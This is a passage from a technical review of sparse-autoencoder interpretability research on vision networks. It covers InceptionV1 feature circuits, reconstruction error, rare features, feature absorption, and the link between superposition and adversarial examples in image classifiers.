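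Testing the circuit properly wouldn't take much more work. Bozoukov's encoder and decoder share their weights, so one can calculate e_jᵀK(Δ)d_i from the existing dictionaries, approximating only the bottlenecks and the final ReLU. One could then remove only the left-facing feature's contribution from many images. If the proposed circuit is right, the mixed4c feature should weaken on left-facing animals but hardly change on right-facing ones. Removing another active feature of similar strength would be a control.

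### Gorton's circuit in the last two layers

Bozoukov mentions the circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b in Gorton's blog post, but doesn't describe its features or how Gorton tested the connections.

The weight formula suits these two layers well because InceptionV1 has no pooling or normalisation between them, apart from the pooling branch inside mixed5b. The 1×1 branch, which supplies 384 of mixed5b's 1,024 channels, has no bottleneck, so only the final ReLU and the reconstruction error make the weights approximate for the part of a feature that lies there. Each pair of features also has a single weight in this branch instead of a spatial kernel.

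### Circuits between concepts

In *Visual Concept Connectome*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) mapped connections between concepts without an SAE. Their method finds visual concepts in several layers, without labels, by grouping image regions with similar activations. It then uses gradients to estimate how strongly each concept in one layer contributes to concepts in later layers. The resulting graph shows, for example, how parts combine into an object. They applied the method to both convolutional networks and transformers, and used the graphs to find where in a network a misclassification arises.

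A graph like this covers many layers at once, so it gives a better overview than a table of weights between two neighbouring layers. It is less suitable for reading an algorithm, because a single connection strength between two concepts doesn't show where one has to be relative to the other, whereas the kernel from "line" to "arch" does. The method also groups whole regions, so it doesn't separate two overlapping features in the same region, but a sparse code would.

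Tests of feature circuits are more thorough in vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to select circuits and measured how much of the model's class score each circuit preserved. In one transformer, circuits of dictionary features preserved 94% of the score on average over circuit sizes, compared with 61% for neurons and 30% for randomly chosen features.

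## What the dictionaries leave out

A circuit of dictionary features can only be as complete as the dictionaries. They fail to reconstruct part of a layer's activity, and they may represent another part with features that are misleading or that nobody can interpret.

### Reconstruction error

An SAE with few active features per position can't reproduce activation vectors exactly. For convolutional networks, published figures on how much is lost measure quite different things. For example, in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the final embeddings of several image models, including a ResNet, then fitted a new linear classifier to the codes.

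| Study | Where the SAE was attached | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | ConvNeXt-Tiny, last stage | 99.8% of variance explained |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Sokoban network | over 90% of variance explained (a condition for selecting SAEs) |
| Nakka | EfficientNet-B5, last layer | AUC less than 2% lower |
| Rao and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50, final vector | ImageNet accuracy 72.9% instead of 73.3% |
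| Olson and colleagues | ResNet, final embedding | ImageNet accuracy 78.3% instead of 80.1% |
| Gorton | InceptionV1, conv2d0 to mixed3b | none given |
| Bozoukov | InceptionV1, mixed4a to mixed4e | none given |

Neither InceptionV1 paper reports variance explained or accuracy, so readers can't tell how much of each layer the dictionaries miss. In mixed3b, Gorton's main dictionary also excludes the 384 channels outside the 5×5 branch.

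The accuracy figures from Rao and colleagues and from Olson and colleagues are probably too high, because a new classifier can learn to compensate for errors that would reduce the original classifier's accuracy. No result in the table shows how much accuracy an ImageNet classifier loses when reconstructions replace the activations of one of its intermediate layers.

The loss can also be larger on unusual images. Olson and colleagues trained their SAE only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The ResNet's accuracy fell by 2% of its original value on ordinary ones, by 12% on pencil sketches (from 28.8% to 25.4%), and by almost half on a set of especially difficult photographs (from 5.0% to 2.6%).

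The share of variance a dictionary explains is a poor guide to how well it preserves the network's behaviour. Suppose a layer has two channels. Relative to its mean, the first is 3 on bright backgrounds and −3 on dark ones, and the second is 1 if an animal has stripes and −1 if it doesn't. If all four combinations are equally common, the first channel has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. A dictionary that reproduces only the first channel therefore explains 90% of the variance. But if the next layer uses the second channel to tell zebras from horses, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance. Reproducing only the second channel would keep accuracy at 100% while explaining 10% of the variance.

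*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports an extreme case of this, in which a few huge activations in some models put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. (These figures are consistent if the direction holds about 99.88% of the variance, since a third of the remaining 0.12% is 0.04%.) Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards lowered the error on the rest by up to 34%. Sharma's 99.8% would be more informative if it were broken down in a similar way.

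In language models, explained variance and how well an SAE preserves the model's predictions can also move in opposite directions. *ReSAE* (2026) removes the linearly predictable part of each layer's activations and trains SAEs on what is left. When these SAEs replaced several layers at once, they explained less variance than ordinary SAEs but preserved the model's predictions better. In one comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with fixed random directions explained at most 43% of the variance, compared with 81% for trained ones, yet preserved the language model's predictions about equally well. Preserving a network's predictions therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary has learned the network's features.

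One remedy is to train the dictionary to preserve the network's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares SAEs trained this way with ordinary SAEs on language models. For a similar loss of performance, the output-trained SAEs needed far fewer active features but reproduced the directions of the activation vectors much less accurately. FACE applies a similar idea to NMF for convolutional classifiers.

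Networks seem to tolerate a fair amount of error in their activations. *Structuring Sparsity* tested this by rounding DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely. Classification and segmentation hardly suffered until the variance explained fell to about 80%, while depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. This is encouraging for SAEs, but DINOv3 is a transformer, and rounding spreads its error over all channels. An SAE may instead drop a whole pattern, like the stripes above, which could do more harm at the same variance explained.

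### Rare and weak features

Training creates a feature only if the feature lowers the loss. Suppose that a pattern of strength s occurs in a share p of activation vectors, and that its direction is perpendicular to all the others. Without a feature for it, each occurrence adds s² to the loss. With one, the best activation under an L1 penalty is s − λ/2, as in the earlier example of shrinkage, and the remaining error and the penalty add up to λs − λ²/4. If s is greater than λ/2, the average saving is therefore

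$$p\left(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

With λ at 0.2, representing a pattern of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.81 per occurrence, while representing a pattern of strength 0.2 lowers it by only 0.01. The weaker pattern would have to be 81 times as common to lower the total loss as much. Representing a pattern of strength 0.1 or less does not lower the loss, however common the pattern is. TopK has no such threshold, but it keeps only the k most active features, so stronger features can still displace a weak one.

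The network may nevertheless depend on weak patterns, because the next layer can multiply a small activation by a large weight.

Rare patterns also have few training examples. A pattern found in one image in 10,000 occurs in about 128 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Gorton takes ten positions from each image, so about 1,280 of the 12.8 million vectors in one pass come from those images, mostly from parts without the pattern. If the pattern covers one of the 784 positions in mixed3b, uniform sampling would sample it 1.6 times per pass on average. If it covers 20 positions, they would be sampled about 33 times in total.

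Because both InceptionV1 papers favour strong positions, the numbers would be higher for a strong pattern and lower for a weak one.

Thirty-three vectors might be enough to identify a clear direction, but they contribute very little to the loss. Learning an equally strong pattern present in 1% of vectors would reduce the loss by almost 4,000 times as much. This fits the allocation model by Michaud and colleagues, who also cite work in which SAEs trained on a language model's activations learned features roughly in order of frequency.

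Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov tests which rare patterns the dictionaries miss. A simple test would be to pick InceptionV1 neurons with a clear meaning, measure the share of each one's variance that the SAE explains, and plot that share against how often the neuron is active. If the share drops sharply for rarely active neurons, the dictionary probably misses other rare patterns as well.

The obvious remedies are a larger dictionary and more positions per image. Another is to train on images where the pattern is common. Wing struts are presumably rare in ImageNet, but Sharma's collection of aircraft photographs had enough biplanes for the SAE to learn a wing-strut feature.

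A pattern that appears in one image in 10,000 may hardly affect a network's average behaviour, and anyone who already knows about the pattern can collect images that contain it. This is less help to someone who hopes a dictionary will reveal a rare pattern they didn't expect, such as a watermark that changes the prediction.

### Spatial arrangement

An ordinary SAE encodes each position separately. If an eye is at one position and a snout is at a position below it, the first code contains "eye" and the second contains "snout", but neither contains "eye above snout". The two features' heatmaps together still record the arrangement, but a person has to compare them to see it. Averaging each heatmap over the image, or keeping only its maximum, removes that information, so a normal face and one with the eye below the snout could get the same summary.

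A single feature can encode the arrangement of an eye and a snout only if the layer already does. That depends on the size of the layer's receptive fields. A unit in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has a receptive field of at most 91 by 91 pixels. If the eye and the snout are 60 pixels apart, a unit halfway between them has both in its receptive field. If the face is twice as large, they are 120 pixels apart, and no unit in that branch can depend on both.

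By the mixed4 layers, receptive fields are large enough to include much more of an animal. Bozoukov's features for animals facing left or right are evidence that these layers encode how parts are arranged, since that determines which way an animal faces. The head-and-neck neurons in *Zoom In* are a similar case.

Neurons in area V4 of the visual cortex respond to the curvature of a boundary together with its position on the object. *Structuring Sparsity* predicts that block-sparse featurizers will find a similar code in layers deeper than the one with the curve detectors. Its InceptionV1 experiment covers only the curve manifold, so the prediction is still untested.

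The weights between features can supply some of what the codes lack. A kernel from "eye" to "dog face", like the earlier one from "line" to "arch", would show where the eye has to be relative to the face. Convolutional sparse coding would go further, because one feature can cover several positions.

There is also a good argument that this isn't an omission. If mixed3b has not yet combined the eye and the snout, its dictionary shouldn't have a feature for the combination. The argument is weaker for a pattern that the layer does represent but spreads over several positions, like the wheel in the earlier example, especially if the next layer always uses the pieces together.

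### Splitting and absorption

Enlarging a dictionary can make some features less useful. In *feature splitting*, several narrow features replace a broader one. A small dictionary's single feature for dogs might split into a feature for each breed in a larger dictionary.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains in the dictionary. For example, a pug feature might also encode what pugs share with other dogs, so the dog feature stays off for pugs. If this happens for 20 of 100 equally common breeds, the dog feature misses a fifth of all dogs, even though every image that activates it shows a dog. Removing the dog feature from the network's activations would also leave the information about those 20 breeds in place.

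The clearest evidence for both problems comes from language models. Bhalla and colleagues found that continuous properties were fragmented, and Tian and colleagues measured lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries, which absorption could explain. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption violates the assumptions of their allocation model.

The evidence for feature splitting in convolutional networks is partial. InceptionV1 dictionaries divide the orientation of curves among many features. The two "bridge" features that Rao and colleagues found in CLIP's ResNet-50 also look like splitting, but confirming this would require showing that a smaller dictionary had a single bridge feature. Gorton and Bozoukov each use one expansion factor per layer, so their results can't show what happens to a feature as the dictionary grows.

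Neither of them tests for absorption either. Gorton's pair of boundary detectors, one general and one for fur, would be a good place to start. One could draw a plain boundary at their preferred orientation and gradually add fur to one side:

- If the general feature stays active while the fur feature rises, there is no absorption.
- If the general feature switches off as the fur feature switches on, the fur feature has absorbed part of its job.

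Repeating this with dictionaries of different sizes would show whether the problem grows with the expansion factor.

Some newer SAEs are designed to prevent absorption. The Matryoshka SAE, which Chiaburu and colleagues list among recent designs, nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activations by itself, so the general features can't depend on the specific ones. Block-sparse featurizers reduce the incentive to split continuous properties.

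Bhalla and colleagues offer perhaps the best defence of ordinary SAEs on this point. If reconstruction is good, the code must preserve the geometry of the activations, even if it divides that geometry awkwardly between features. They argue that this awkward division also explains why dictionaries differ between runs, why changing a single feature often works poorly, and why automated descriptions of single features can fail. On this view, features should be interpreted in groups rather than one at a time. But the defence depends on good reconstruction, which the InceptionV1 papers don't report, and on a reliable way to find the groups.

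### Adversarial examples and superposition

An *adversarial example* is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Viewed on its own, the change usually looks like noise. If dictionary features are supposed to explain what a network does, they should also explain these errors.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition could cause adversarial examples, but hesitated to say how often it does. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that it is a major cause and possibly the main one.

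The proposed mechanism is that small overlaps add up. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 400 unrelated features. Activating one of these features at a strength of 0.05 raises the cat reading by only 0.0025, which a threshold can easily remove. Activating all 400 at that strength raises it by 1, as much as a real cat would. Ordinary photographs almost never activate so many of these features together, but an attacker can search for a change to the image that does.

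Gorton and Lewis first tested this on small networks that compress 100 synthetic features into 20 dimensions. When they made the features sparser, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to attack. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the features were arranged in pairs of opposite directions. *Adversarial training*, in which a network trains on attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones, made the networks more robust and reduced their superposition.

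For a more realistic test, Gorton and Lewis used four ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, one normally and three against attacks of increasing strength. Nobody can count the true features in such a network, so they used SAE reconstruction error as an indirect measure of superposition. They reasoned that a layer with more features, and more overlap between them, should be harder for an SAE of a given size to reconstruct. They trained SAEs with an expansion factor of 8 on the outputs of the four residual stages. With 8, 16 or 32 active features, the TopK SAEs consistently reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks better.

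Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. Robust networks may represent fewer features. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, perhaps because the network stops using fine textures that an attacker could exploit. Suppose one network represents 400 perpendicular features in 512 channels and another represents 300. Neither uses superposition, but the second network's activations would probably be easier to reconstruct with 32 active features. If PCA also reconstructed the robust networks' activations better, lower-dimensional activations could explain much of the result.

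They also counted the active SAE features for 100,000 images before and after two kinds of attack, FGSM and PGD. FGSM changes the image in a single step, while PGD takes many small steps and is usually more successful.

| Layer | Original images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

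PGD nearly triples the number of active features in the last stage, which fits the idea that attacks combine many small effects. But an SAE trained on ordinary photographs might use more features for any unusual input, and the paper doesn't include random changes of the same size as a control. FGSM is a partial substitute, and it hardly affects the last stage. Comparing successful and failed attacks would also help, since the extra features should be more common when the prediction changes.

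The paper describes a ResNet-18 whose four stages have 256 to 2,048 channels, but those are the widths of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has 64 to 512. It is unclear whether the paper names the wrong network or gives the wrong widths.

The largest limitation, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, is that they couldn't change the amount of superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer by passing image classifiers' final activations through a narrow layer. The layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the directions for different classes have to overlap. These directions are the rows of the classifier's weight matrix, so finding them doesn't require an SAE.

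For a vision transformer with ten classes, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at well with two dimensions but poorly with ten. The correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.89 and 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s in this way and found that a narrower layer again produced more overlap. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary. Their main evidence concerns the final layer, so it doesn't establish that overlaps in earlier convolutional layers cause adversarial examples.

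An older explanation, by Ilyas and colleagues, is that networks use patterns that predict the class but that people can't see. They trained a network on attacked images labelled with the wrong class that the attack aimed for, and it learned to classify ordinary images correctly. If they are right, a dictionary could contain an accurate feature for such a pattern, and a researcher might discard it as uninterpretable. Gorton and Lewis think instead that the attack slightly activates many useful features, and that the new network learns from the combination.

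To test whether a dictionary contains what the attack exploits, one could replace a layer's activations on an attacked image with the SAE's reconstruction and run the rest of the network. If the prediction stays wrong, the dictionary's features carry the effect of the attack. If it becomes correct again, the effect was probably in the reconstruction error. The same replacement on the original image would be the control. Gorton and Lewis don't report this test.

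The ResNet results still give supporters of SAEs some encouragement, because a PGD attack that is invisible in the image clearly changes the number of active features in the last stage. If superposition turns out to be a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, adversarially trained networks should also have features that are easier to separate, and it would be natural to train dictionaries on them next.
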